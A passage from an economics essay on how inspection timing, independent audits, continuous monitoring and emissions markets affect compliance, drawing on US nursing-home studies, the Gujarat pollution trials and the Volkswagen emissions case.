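| Random | Constant hazard from the first day | 1.00 |

A 16-week break therefore requires the regulator to make only about 5 percent more visits. Firms keep working during the break because they know an inspection may come as soon as it ends, and their effort during the break still affects quality at that point. If firms could restore their quality overnight, they would have no reason to work during the break.

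In the model, random timing becomes more attractive relative to regular reviews as inspections or the firm's effort become more expensive. Varas and colleagues use the model to explain why US aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, whereas restaurant inspectors come unannounced. Finding a fault in an aircraft may prevent a disaster, while a restaurant that knew the date could clean up just for the inspector. They expect that adding fines to the model would make regular reviews more attractive, because firms would need less encouragement from inspections. In another model, regular visits work best when firms also report on themselves.

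### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The economists Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle found that the best timing also depends on the kind of work. In their model, a person running a project can work or shirk. Work may produce a breakthrough and shirking may cause a breakdown, either of which ends the project. An inspection reveals any past shirking, and if there was any, the employer ends the project early. The employer wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the person working.

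In a simple example, a researcher has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough in each month of work and no chance while shirking. The funder can inspect after six months, or toss a coin and inspect after either one month or eleven. Either way, a researcher who shirks throughout loses the grant after six months on average. But a breakthrough ends the project, and the funder only pays for an inspection if the project is still running. If the researcher works, the funder has a 53 percent chance of paying for the six-month inspection and an average chance of 61 percent with the coin toss. A fixed date therefore deters a patient researcher equally well at a lower expected cost. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that predictable inspections suit innovation.

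Suppose a guard at a nuclear plant prevents accidents by working, and shirking brings a 10 percent chance each month of an accident that ends the job. If the guard works, the employer pays for one inspection under either plan. A guard who shirks faces the inspection only if no accident happens first. The chance of facing it is 53 percent with the fixed date and 61 percent with the coin toss, so the same spending on inspections deters more when the date is random.

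Under the coin toss, a guard who isn't inspected in the first month can shirk for the next ten months without risk of inspection. A constant hazard of inspection removes this safe period, and Ball and Knoepfle prove that it is the cheapest schedule when work mainly prevents breakdowns.

They assume that the evidence of shirking never fades. Under that assumption, regular and random inspections would be equally good if work affected neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, because a shirker could not escape detection by knowing the date. But random timing is best if someone can quickly erase the evidence by working hard just before an inspection, like a student cramming for an exam. A regulator facing hidden non-compliance should therefore pay more attention to how quickly the evidence disappears than to whether the firm innovates.

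### How nursing homes behave between inspections

These ideas are hard to test because regulators usually see how a firm behaves only when they inspect it. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found an exception in US nursing homes, which must submit daily payroll records and regular health assessments of their patients.

State inspectors must visit every nursing home unannounced at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team usually stays for about five days and checks for more than 200 kinds of violation. The results appear online and count the most toward a home's star rating. Serious violations can lead to fines, and a home that fails to correct its problems within six months may lose its public funding.

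Nursing homes don't know the date of their next inspection, but they can make a good guess because about 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The weekly inspection hazard stays close to zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the hazard for eight other US inspection programmes, including those for mines, public housing and New York restaurants. In each programme, the time since the last inspection helped predict the next.

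To measure effort, they combined data into a weekly index. Most of it reflects staffing, such as hours of care per resident and how many of those hours registered nurses provide. The index also includes how many residents the home physically restrains or gives antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. They then compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle, using staffing data from 2017 to 2019.

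Effort jumps during the inspection and stays fairly high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its violations. It is low and flat between weeks 21 and 30, when the risk of an inspection is smallest, then climbs again as the next visit becomes likely. Patient survival over the following four weeks shows the same U shape. Across the cycle, a one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality. Most homes vary their effort by much less than that between inspections, so the change in risk for any one patient is small.

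Admitting healthier patients does not appear to explain why survival improves before an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from their age, illnesses and other information recorded before admission, and the average prediction hardly changed over the inspection cycle. Homes also raised their effort sooner in states with shorter cycles, as expected if they were responding to the risk of a visit. For-profit homes responded more than non-profits. The pattern in survival persisted when the researchers followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than postpone deaths by a few weeks.

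This is good evidence that predictable timing affects care, although the payroll data cover only three years and other factors influence every part of the cycle. The high effort just after an inspection, for example, may come from the threat of a return visit or from the home's attempts to fix what the inspectors found. The rise after week 35 is easier to interpret because no recent inspection can explain it.

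In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) looked more closely at the days around each inspection. On the day with the largest response, homes added an average of 10.2 nurse hours and 6.6 nursing assistant hours. They also admitted 9 percent fewer patients. Temporary discharges rose by 4 percent, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and took them back within two weeks. Staffing and admissions returned to normal as soon as the inspectors left.

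Some of the extra staff may have helped the inspectors with interviews and records, but having fewer patients and more nurses also makes a home look better than it usually is. The ratings still helped distinguish better homes from worse ones. Chen and Dillender estimated that going to a home with an above-median inspection rating reduced a patient's 90-day mortality by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Families can therefore use the ratings to compare homes, but a regulator checking whether a home meets a minimum standard may get too favourable a result.

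### Simulating a different schedule

No home in the data faced a fully random or fully fixed schedule, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate what would happen under each. In the model, a home chooses its effort every week by weighing the cost against the chance that an inspection will come soon and the home will benefit from that effort. Costs rise faster than effort, and sudden changes are also disproportionately expensive because a home can't easily hire and dismiss nurses from one week to the next. The researchers chose the model's parameters to match the observed rise in effort and the violations that inspectors found.

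In the model, an inspection's result depends on a weighted average of the home's effort in recent weeks. The estimates suggest that about three-quarters of the weight falls on the latest week and most of the rest on the week before. Neglecting patients in the third month after an inspection would therefore have little effect on the result of an inspection in the twelfth.

The simulations suggest that the threat of inspection under the current system saves 886 lives a year compared with no inspections at all. If inspections were equally frequent but had the same chance of happening every week, they would save another 92, an increase of 10 percent. If every home knew its inspection week in advance, they would save about 115 fewer than now, a decrease of 12.9 percent. The table shows the number of lives saved each year for different frequencies:

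| Number of inspections | Fully predictable | Current timing | Fully unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent fewer | 576 | 661 | 735 |
| Current number | 771 | 886 | 978 |
| 25 percent more | 973 | 1,112 | 1,225 |

Unpredictable timing therefore achieves the same as inspecting about 10 percent more often. In the data, homes' effort rises quickly as the weekly hazard of inspection moves away from zero, then more slowly as the hazard gets higher. Moving some of the hazard from the end of the cycle to the beginning therefore increases early effort by more than it reduces later effort. The gap between predictable and unpredictable timing also widens as inspections become more frequent.

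Random timing gives the regulator less information, as the model by Varas and colleagues would suggest, but the loss in US nursing homes is small. Gandhi and colleagues measured how much the regulator knows about a home's current quality in an average week, on a scale from zero (no inspections) to 100 percent (perfect knowledge). The figure falls from 56.3 percent under current timing to 54.8 percent under unpredictable timing, a relative loss of 2.7 percent. Fully predictable inspections would raise the current figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To prefer the current schedule, a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year.

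The comparison between schedules is more reliable than the total of 886. To estimate the total, the researchers had to predict how homes would behave if inspections stopped altogether, which their data don't cover. The data are better suited to predicting the effect of a steady, moderate risk of inspection, because current timing already includes weeks with almost no risk and weeks with a high risk. Still, the reported confidence interval for the extra lives saved by unpredictable timing, 88 to 96, is too narrow to take literally, because it reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the possibility that homes would respond to a new system in ways the model leaves out.

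The 10 percent gain is smaller than in the worked example, where a lottery eliminated violations altogether. Nursing homes already face several months of uncertainty about the inspection date, and they can't change their staffing as easily as a factory can switch off a filter. They start preparing early and relax gradually, so even predictable inspections affect their behavior for more than a few days.

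### Running random inspections

Fully random inspections would break the current rules for nursing homes. If every home had a 1 in 53 chance of an inspection each week, about 29 percent of the gaps between visits would exceed the 15-month limit, and 14 percent would exceed two years. Congress could relax the limit, but some homes would then go a long time without an inspection. A state could keep the limit and add a few repeat visits in the first 35 weeks after an inspection. This would probably achieve part of the gain from random timing, since homes respond most to the first increases in the risk of inspection.

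Random timing also makes it harder to plan inspectors' work, and many state health departments already struggle to carry out the inspections the law requires. In a state with 300 homes, a separate lottery for each home would produce an average of between five and six inspections a week, but sometimes only two and sometimes ten. The state can keep the workload steady by drawing the same number of homes from the full list every week, and each home still faces a constant risk of inspection. Varas and colleagues note that a regulator with many firms can also use such a rule to commit itself, by promising to inspect a certain share of them in every period. Inspectors would still have to travel more, because visiting neighbouring sites together would warn the later ones, as happened with restaurants in Los Angeles.

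A leaked date is more useful to a firm that could not have guessed it, so random inspections increase the temptation to tip firms off. Chen and Dillender mention press reports that some nursing homes learn of inspections in advance. They could not test this properly with the official start dates, which are unreliable partly because inspectors sometimes reschedule. Gandhi and colleagues found that homes mostly respond to the general risk of an inspection and not to leaked dates, but this might change if that risk no longer helped them predict when inspectors would come. A state could draw the names of homes only a few days ahead to leave less time for leaks, but its inspectors would then have little notice of where they would be working.

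Even without a leak, a firm learns of an inspection when the inspectors arrive. A coal mine can then hide a violation within a few minutes. A nursing home needs longer to bring in more nurses, but it can call them in for the second day of a five-day inspection. Inspectors can partly correct for this by checking payroll records from the weeks before they arrived to see how many people were working then.

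A lottery also does not use what inspectors know about which firms are likely to break the rules. In the Indian state of Gujarat, random extra visits to factories found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

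## Factories in Gujarat: independent auditors, extra inspections and continuous monitors

Choosing which firms to inspect by a lottery over all of them wastes the most visits when the regulator already knows which firms pollute most. Economists tested this in Gujarat, a state in western India with 5 percent of the country's population and 19 percent of its registered manufacturing output. The environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), oversees about 20,000 plants. Between 2009 and 2021 it took part in four trials of auditors, inspections, continuous monitors and a market for pollution permits. Each trial randomly assigned some plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one, so at the start the two groups differed only by chance.

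Indian law limits the concentration of each pollutant in a plant's wastewater and chimney gas. For particles in chimney gas, the limit is usually 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) can close a plant that exceeds a limit by cutting off its water and electricity, typically for several weeks, but it mostly reserves this for the worst offenders. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that many plants had installed treatment equipment under pressure from GPCB and then, by some accounts, left it unused to save money. Such a plant can turn the equipment on just for an inspector's visit.

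### Auditors the plant does not choose

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that GPCB's own inspections weren't enough. It ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant hires and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, and measures the main pollutants.

The court saw the conflict of interest and tried to limit it. Auditors need degrees in relevant subjects and a new certificate from GPCB every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. GPCB can also decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But the plant still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client.

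The prices suggest that many auditors never took the measurements. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a full set of tests at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some of the most reputable auditors told the researchers that they had cut back on audits because they couldn't produce accurate ones at a profit. GPCB considered the reports too unreliable to act on. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that GPCB never followed them up.

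The first trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 had to use a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Technical staff, mostly from engineering colleges, returned to the plants after a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits, usually within a week or so, and repeated the measurements. In the first year, auditors knew about these backchecks but faced no specific penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

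At a rate of one backcheck for every five visits, an auditor with ten plants, who makes 30 visits a year, can expect about six backchecks. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck, the auditor's chance of going a year without one is about 1 in 800. A single mismatch proves little, since a plant's emissions can change within a week, but such changes would not explain readings that are consistently lower than the backchecks. Like a firm under random inspection, the auditor cannot predict which visits will be checked, and so cannot tell which readings are safe to falsify.

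The particle readings show how auditors had been cheating. Under the old system, nearly three-quarters of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. In the backchecks, fewer than one in five plants had readings in that range.

| Particle readings just below the limit | According to auditors | According to backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

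A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble and looks more believable than a very low one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network that helped run the trials, reports that 59 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while auditors under the old system had reported 7 percent.

The reform made auditors 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. By the end of the trial, their reports did not differ significantly from the backchecks on average, though too many particle readings had still clustered below the limit during the trial. Many audit firms worked in both groups, as J-PAL points out, so they already had the skills to measure pollution correctly, and better auditors joining the reformed system can't alone explain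 the improvement.

Plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, independent teams measured emissions at both groups of plants. GPCB had promised not to use these results for enforcement, so plants had little reason to clean up for the survey. J-PAL reports that plants in the reformed system had cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 percent.

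The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Auditors no longer depended on the plant for their next contract, they faced backchecks, and in the second year they earned more for accuracy. They also received nearly twice the usual fee, enough to pay for the tests. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they might have been independent and still unable to afford the tests.

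The money in the central pool came from research funds, so a permanent scheme would need another source, which could be a standard fee paid by the regulated plants. An auditor would have no reason to please a plant that could neither choose the auditor nor change the payment. A plant could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to make up for the income the auditor risks losing by failing backchecks.

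### Twice as many inspections

The second trial, run alongside the first, tested whether GPCB's own inspectors would achieve more if they visited more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that GPCB had too few staff and made only about half the inspections its rules required. The trial covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit trial, and 481 of the 960 were chosen at random for extra visits.

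To carry out the extra inspections, GPCB rehired retired scientists and paired them with serving engineers. Each chosen plant received one visit at the start of the year and then had a two-in-three chance of another in every following quarter. The teams learned each morning which plants to visit that day. Their reports went to the same officials as any other inspection report, and those officials decided on penalties as usual.

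| Outcome | Usual inspections | Extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants inspected less than once a year | 44% | 8% |
| Plants caught at over five times a legal limit, first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants caught at over ten times a legal limit, first year | 12 | 10 |
| Pollutant readings within the limit at the end | 61% | About 65% |

The extra visits more than doubled the number of citations for breaking pollution limits, but they hardly affected what plants did. The share of readings within the limit rose by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that chance would produce about one time in eleven. Average pollution fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Plants with and without the extra visits spent similar amounts on equipment to reduce pollution.

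Most of the plants that improved seem to have been only slightly over a limit, so a small reduction was enough to bring them below it. This explains why compliance could rise a little without much change in total pollution. The dirtiest plants did not respond noticeably.

One reason is that a citation rarely led to anything worse. GPCB kept its costly penalties mainly for plants with readings at least five times a limit, and the extra visits found almost no more of these. For a plant at twice the limit, the penalty in the deterrence condition was close to zero, so doubling the chance of being caught barely raised the expected penalty. Plants also had easy ways to respond to a bad result. One plant with high readings wrote to GPCB that the cooling system on its scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of the gas, had failed at the time of the visit but was now "working properly".

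Plants also underestimated the increase in inspections, which GPCB had not announced. When the researchers asked how many visits they had received in 2010, plants in the extra-inspection group reported only 0.71 more than the others, less than half the true difference. A regulator that wants to deter violations by raising the risk of inspection should probably tell firms it is doing so, as in the models where it publicly commits to a schedule.

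The two trials overlapped, and better audits reduced pollution among plants with the usual inspections, but the researchers found no clear reduction among plants that also received extra inspections. Perhaps GPCB learned nothing from honest audits that extra inspections had not already revealed. But extra inspections achieved little on their own, so this explanation is not very satisfying, and Duflo and colleagues called the size of the effect puzzling. The 28 percent reduction is therefore good evidence of what better audits do under ordinary inspection, but weaker evidence of what they would do under a more active regulator.

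### Choosing plants and choosing dates

The extra visits may also have achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, modelled how GPCB chose which plants to inspect. When the choice was its own, GPCB inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. The simulations suggest that inspections chosen by GPCB reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

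This factor of three is less certain than the other results because it comes from a model, not a direct comparison of visits, and depends on how well the model captures GPCB's choices and the plants' reactions. The direct evidence is consistent with it, though. Adding randomly assigned inspections more than doubled the total but uncovered only two more plants polluting at over five times a limit, and two fewer at over ten times. GPCB apparently already knew about most of its extreme polluters.

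The inspection models in the previous section assume that all firms are alike, or at least that the regulator can't tell them apart, so the regulator loses nothing by treating them equally. In Gujarat, plants differed enormously, and GPCB could partly tell which were worst from past readings, public complaints and the type of plant. A lottery that gave every plant the same chance of a visit made no use of this information.

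However, the trial did not compare random dates with fixed ones, and GPCB's ordinary inspections did not follow a strict calendar. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether a plant should be able to predict its next visit, and much more on whether the regulator should visit all plants equally often. A regulator can use what it knows about each plant to decide how often to visit and still choose the dates at random.

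Suppose the regulator can make 200 visits a year to 100 plants, 20 of which it suspects of serious violations. A lottery with equal odds would give each plant an average of two visits. With the same 200 visits, the regulator could instead average six for each suspect and one for every other plant. The chance of a visit on any given day would then be about 1 in 61 for a suspect and 1 in 365 for the rest, and no plant could predict its next visit from the last one.

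Even a regulator with useful suspicions has good reasons to keep some visits random. If it only visits known offenders, it will never learn about the others, and a plant with a clean record can start polluting with little risk of being caught. A random sample tests whether the regulator's suspicions are right. The extra visits in Gujarat provided a fairly good test, showing that GPCB was not overlooking a large group of extreme polluters. GPCB was less successful at identifying ordinary polluters. Duflo and colleagues concluded that GPCB's information about pollution was poor overall and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

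A lottery also limits what a dishonest official can do. GPCB seems to have used its freedom to target the worst polluters, but inspectors elsewhere might use it to spare their friends or demand bribes. How much choice inspectors should have depends on how much they know and how far the public can trust them, and the answer for Gujarat may not apply to other agencies.

### Continuous monitors without legal force

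If GPCB mainly lacked good information, an obvious solution was to measure emissions all the time. A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) does this with an instrument in the smokestack. Most of the devices in Surat detect the electric charge that particles transfer as they pass a probe. A technician must calibrate each device by taking ordinary samples from the stack and comparing its signal with the weight of particles in them. The device then sends its readings to GPCB over the internet.

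Continuous monitors take a reading every minute, so a plant can't hide a violation between inspections, even if the evidence disappears quickly.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, tested whether this was enough to reduce pollution. They selected 373 plants around Surat, almost all in the textile industry. The devices were new to India and difficult to set up, so GPCB introduced them in phases. The researchers drew lots to decide which plants went first, then compared 141 early plants with 139 that were due to connect last.

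From March 2018, GPCB sent automatic messages each week to the five plants with the worst readings, if those readings exceeded the limit. A plant that stayed among the worst five for a second week would receive a letter, and after a third it would have to meet officials. After a fourth, GPCB would visit the plant and take a sample by hand. Plants that failed to send enough data faced similar steps. GPCB introduced these steps gradually and only began the visits in September, three months before the researchers started their final measurements.

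By the end, 97 percent of the early plants were sending data to GPCB, while none of the late ones were. But the two groups' pollution did not differ significantly. In samples from 240 plants, the average particle concentration was about 20 milligrams per cubic metre lower in the early group, against an overall average of 185. Given the margin of error, the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 76 milligrams to a rise of about 37. Observers also compared the colour of the smoke with a standard chart, and their readings showed no significant difference between the groups.

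The researchers suggest two main explanations besides the limited precision. The first is that about 40 percent of the late plants had already installed devices that weren't yet sending data. If having a device changes behaviour, perhaps because managers can see their own emissions or expect GPCB to see them soon, both groups would have improved and the comparison would miss part of the effect. Average concentrations fell from 338 to 185 milligrams between the first survey and the last, but many other things could have changed over those years, so this is weak evidence that the devices helped.

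The second explanation is that high readings had no direct legal consequence. Indian rules required a sample taken in person to prove that a plant had exceeded the concentration limit. GPCB could use the devices to decide where to send inspectors, but it could not penalise a plant for the readings. A plant with a week of high readings could expect a text message, and an inspector came only after it had stayed among the worst five for four weeks. Even then, the plant only had to meet the limit on the day of the visit.

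The second explanation seems more important. If owning a device were enough to make a plant cut its pollution, the late plants without one should still have been dirtier than the early plants. Only a fairly large effect of ownership, or bad luck with the samples, could hide that difference. Plants would plausibly ignore readings that couldn't lead to a penalty, since for years GPCB had rarely punished ordinary violations found in person.

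The trial's sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect, though the results make a large one unlikely. The researchers had planned for 350 plants and hoped to detect a fall of about 20 percent, but they ended up with fewer plants and much more variable measurements. When they repeated the analysis with logarithms, which gives less weight to a few very dirty plants, they couldn't rule out a fall of up to about 14 percent.

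Continuous monitors also brought back the conflict of interest from the audit trial, because vendors calibrated many of the first devices at the plants' expense. In 2017 GPCB noticed that devices calibrated by plants gave consistently lower readings than earlier manual inspections. It ordered independent calibrations, which showed that true emissions were much higher. A wrong calibration is in one respect worse than a false audit reading, because it lowers every later measurement. A regulator therefore also needs something like a backcheck for the instruments.

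### A market with automatic fines

The fourth trial put a price on the emissions that the monitors recorded. In 2019 GPCB opened the world's first market for particle emissions, also in Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 large plants that burned coal or other solid fuel, all of which had to install CEMS. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the old concentration limit.

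GPCB set a cap on the total weight of particles that the plants in the market could emit. It then issued permits, each allowing one kilogram of emissions, for periods of four to six weeks. Plants received 80 percent of the permits for free, in proportion to their boiler capacity, and GPCB offered the rest at auction. Plants could buy extra permits if they expected to emit more than their permits allowed, or sell permits they didn't need. After each period, they had one more week to trade before GPCB compared each plant's permits with its emissions.

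A plant paid a fine of 200 rupees for each kilogram of emissions its permits didn't cover. GPCB deducted the fine from a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees, that each plant had paid in advance, so it did not have to take the plant to court or send a bill. The plant then had to top up the deposit.

Permits traded at between 5 and 16 rupees per kilogram, so the fine of 200 rupees was at least twelve times the cost of complying. Under the deterrence condition, that fine outweighs a saving of 16 rupees as long as the chance of detection exceeds 8 percent, and continuous monitoring made the chance much higher than that. A market with continuous monitoring can therefore manage with modest fines, while a regulator that visits once a month has to threaten much larger ones.

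Plants could still have tried to avoid detection by switching off the device. GPCB therefore filled gaps in the data with high estimates, which became more punitive as a plant's missing data increased. Mu and colleagues proposed a similar rule for missing air-monitoring data in the United States. Plants in the market reported more of their data than the control plants, although the control plants had largely caught up by the end.

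GPCB had to show early on that it would enforce the rules. In the first period, two plants emitted more than their permits allowed. One exceeded its permits by 472 kilograms and lost the corresponding part of its deposit. The other exceeded its permits by 3,260 kilograms and had not paid a deposit, so GPCB ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

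Over the ten periods of the trial, which ran from September 2019 to April 2021 with a break for the Covid-19 lockdown, plants held enough permits 99 percent of the time. This figure includes extra permits that GPCB granted after the lockdown to plants that were closed but had high estimated emissions because they sent no data. Without those permits, it would be 97 percent. Before the market, about two-thirds of the same plants had met the concentration limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a very dirty plant can comply with the market by buying permits, whereas under the old rules it would have been in violation.

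Emissions are therefore a better measure of success. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those outside it. The estimate depends on how the researchers filled in missing readings, and is lowest when they used only months with actual data. They can't rule out that plants polluted more while their devices weren't reporting, but the market group had so few missing readings that emissions during the gaps would have had to be far higher than usual to change the result much.

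The reduction cost little. Nearly every plant already owned some equipment for removing particles from its chimney gas, and the market did not noticeably change how much plants invested in it. They probably ran and maintained what they had more carefully. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading made the running cost of controlling pollution 11 percent lower than it would have been for the same total emissions without trading, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply made larger cuts. They also estimate that the benefits of expanding the market, mostly from longer lives, would be at least 25 times the costs.

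### How much the penalty explains

The third and fourth trials suggest that measuring pollution does little unless the readings have consequences. In the market trial, both groups of plants had the same instruments, but plants outside the market emitted more even though GPCB could see their data. Measurement alone therefore can't explain the difference. The penalty may not fully explain it either, because the market did more than add a penalty.

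| | CEMS trial | Market trial |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 141 early and 139 late plants | 162 plants in the market and 156 outside |
| Monitors in the comparison group | About 40% installed, none sending data | Required at all plants |
| Rule for the treated plants | Existing limit on concentration | Cap on total weight, with tradable permits |
| Response to high readings | Messages, meetings and possible visits | Automatic fine if permits fell short |
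| Effect on emissions | None detected | 20–30% lower |

The old limit applied to the concentration of particles in chimney gas. A plant that met it could double its working hours and its pollution without breaking any rule. The market charged for every kilogram of particles, which gave plants a reason to clean the gas. Unlike a fine for exceeding the old limit, it also gave them a reason to burn less fuel or run for fewer hours, and it gave the cleanest plants a reason to improve further, since they could sell the permits they no longer needed.

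GPCB also tightened the cap. It had first set it at 280 tons a month, assuming that plants would always run at full capacity and emit at the highest legal concentration. When the monitors showed that this was too generous, and permits turned out to be cheap, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. Part of the reduction in emissions therefore came from a stricter rule, not from better enforcement of the old one. Greenstone and colleagues name three causes (the level of the initial cap, the later cuts to it and higher compliance) but don't estimate how much each contributed.

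The timing suggests that the cuts to the cap were not the only reason emissions were lower in the market. Plants in the market were already emitting about 300 kilograms a month less than the others when the first real trading period began, before GPCB had lowered the cap. By then they had gone through two practice periods and knew that fines were coming. However, many plants were still not reporting complete data, so this early gap is less reliable than the later ones.

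To isolate the effect of the penalty, GPCB would have to keep the old concentration limit, install CEMS in every plant and automatically fine a random half of the plants for exceeding it. Nobody has run that trial. The monitors alone may also have had a modest effect that the CEMS trial was too small to detect. The later article describes the CEMS trial as showing that CEMS alone had "no effect", which is a stronger claim than the trial's data support. The most plausible reading is still that the automatic fine was necessary, since a cap that GPCB did not enforce would probably have ended up like the old limit. Nobody knows how much of the 20 to 30 percent the fine would have achieved without the new cap.

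The market also shows that a regulator can benefit from having less discretion over penalties. GPCB's freedom to choose which plants to inspect helped it find the worst polluters, but its freedom to choose penalties left most violations unpunished. In the market, the readings determined the fine, so officials did not have to decide each time whether a violation was serious enough to act on. Plants could then predict what even a small violation would cost.

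### What India did next

In 2014, before India knew whether CEMS worked, the national pollution regulator required large plants in 17 industries to install them. But a regulator that saw a plant exceed the limit still needed a sample taken by hand to punish it, and state regulators made little use of the CEMS data in enforcement, according to Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, an earlier draft of the market study. They name the southern state of Tamil Nadu as a prominent exception. Much of the country therefore adopted something close to the system in the third trial.

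According to J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth and Air Quality*, Gujarat extended the market to 294 plants in Surat in 2022, and a year later it opened a second market in Ahmedabad that reached 120 plants. It planned to add up to 600 more plants across the state by 2025. Neighbouring Maharashtra has been working with the researchers on a market for sulphur dioxide.

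Emissions markets will probably expand more slowly than the trial's results might suggest. In the May 2025 article *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Karthik Ganesan of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, a research institute in New Delhi, said that such markets need extensive staff training and investment, and may take years to make an appreciable difference in India. Other states will have less help than Surat, where a team of researchers worked with the regulator for about a decade and the first monitors took years to install and calibrate.

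The readings will also need protection from tampering. When a high reading led only to a text message, a plant gained little by tampering with its monitor. In an emissions market, every kilogram of pollution the monitor misses saves the plant money, so independent calibration becomes more important as penalties become more effective.

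## False readings: Volkswagen's cars and China's power plants and air stations

When high pollution readings cost a firm money, the firm can gain by lowering the readings instead of the pollution. Volkswagen did this in the United States with cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only during official tests. In China, power plants and city governments ran the instruments that regulators used to judge them, so they could lower the readings more simply.

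### Cars that recognised the test

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the model has to meet EPA's emission limits in a laboratory test. The car is driven in place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its wheels, and follows a published drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds. Every model goes through the same cycle, which makes the results easy to compare but also lets carmakers know exactly what the test will look like.

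In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began to design a diesel engine for the US market, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, was about to become stricter. According to *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a January 2017 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, the engineers realised that they couldn't build an engine that met the limit and would also sell well, so they wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles used in emissions tests. The car ran its emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where NOx rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

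Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode, which kept emissions within legal limits, was straining the exhaust system. To limit the time spent in that mode, Volkswagen changed the software in 2014 so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. It also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably. Volkswagen gave owners the change as a software update that it said would improve durability and emissions.

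The first good evidence came from a small road test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in normal traffic. The project's budget was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California, as they report in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle at a state laboratory. The limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

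| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 g/km (half the limit) | 0.016 g/km (just over a third of the limit) |
| Five routes on the road | 15–35 times the limit | 5–20 times the limit |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Harder driving conditions do not explain this gap well, because the engines were already warm on the road, whereas the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which usually raises NOx. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly roads.

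The report didn't name the manufacturers, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both high emitters as Volkswagens. California's air regulator, working with EPA, questioned the company for more than 18 months and tested the cars itself. Volkswagen employees blamed the high emissions on innocent technical faults. EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale.

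Choosing test dates at random would not have helped EPA expose the cars sooner, because the software would still have recognised the drive cycle and produced clean exhaust. A predictable test procedure has the same weakness as a predictable date, since either one lets the firm comply only while someone is measuring. The violation was even harder to detect in the car than in the factory where evidence lingered for three days, because the exhaust was gone within moments. The software stayed in every car, and an inspector who could read it might have found it at any time, but the official test measured only the exhaust.

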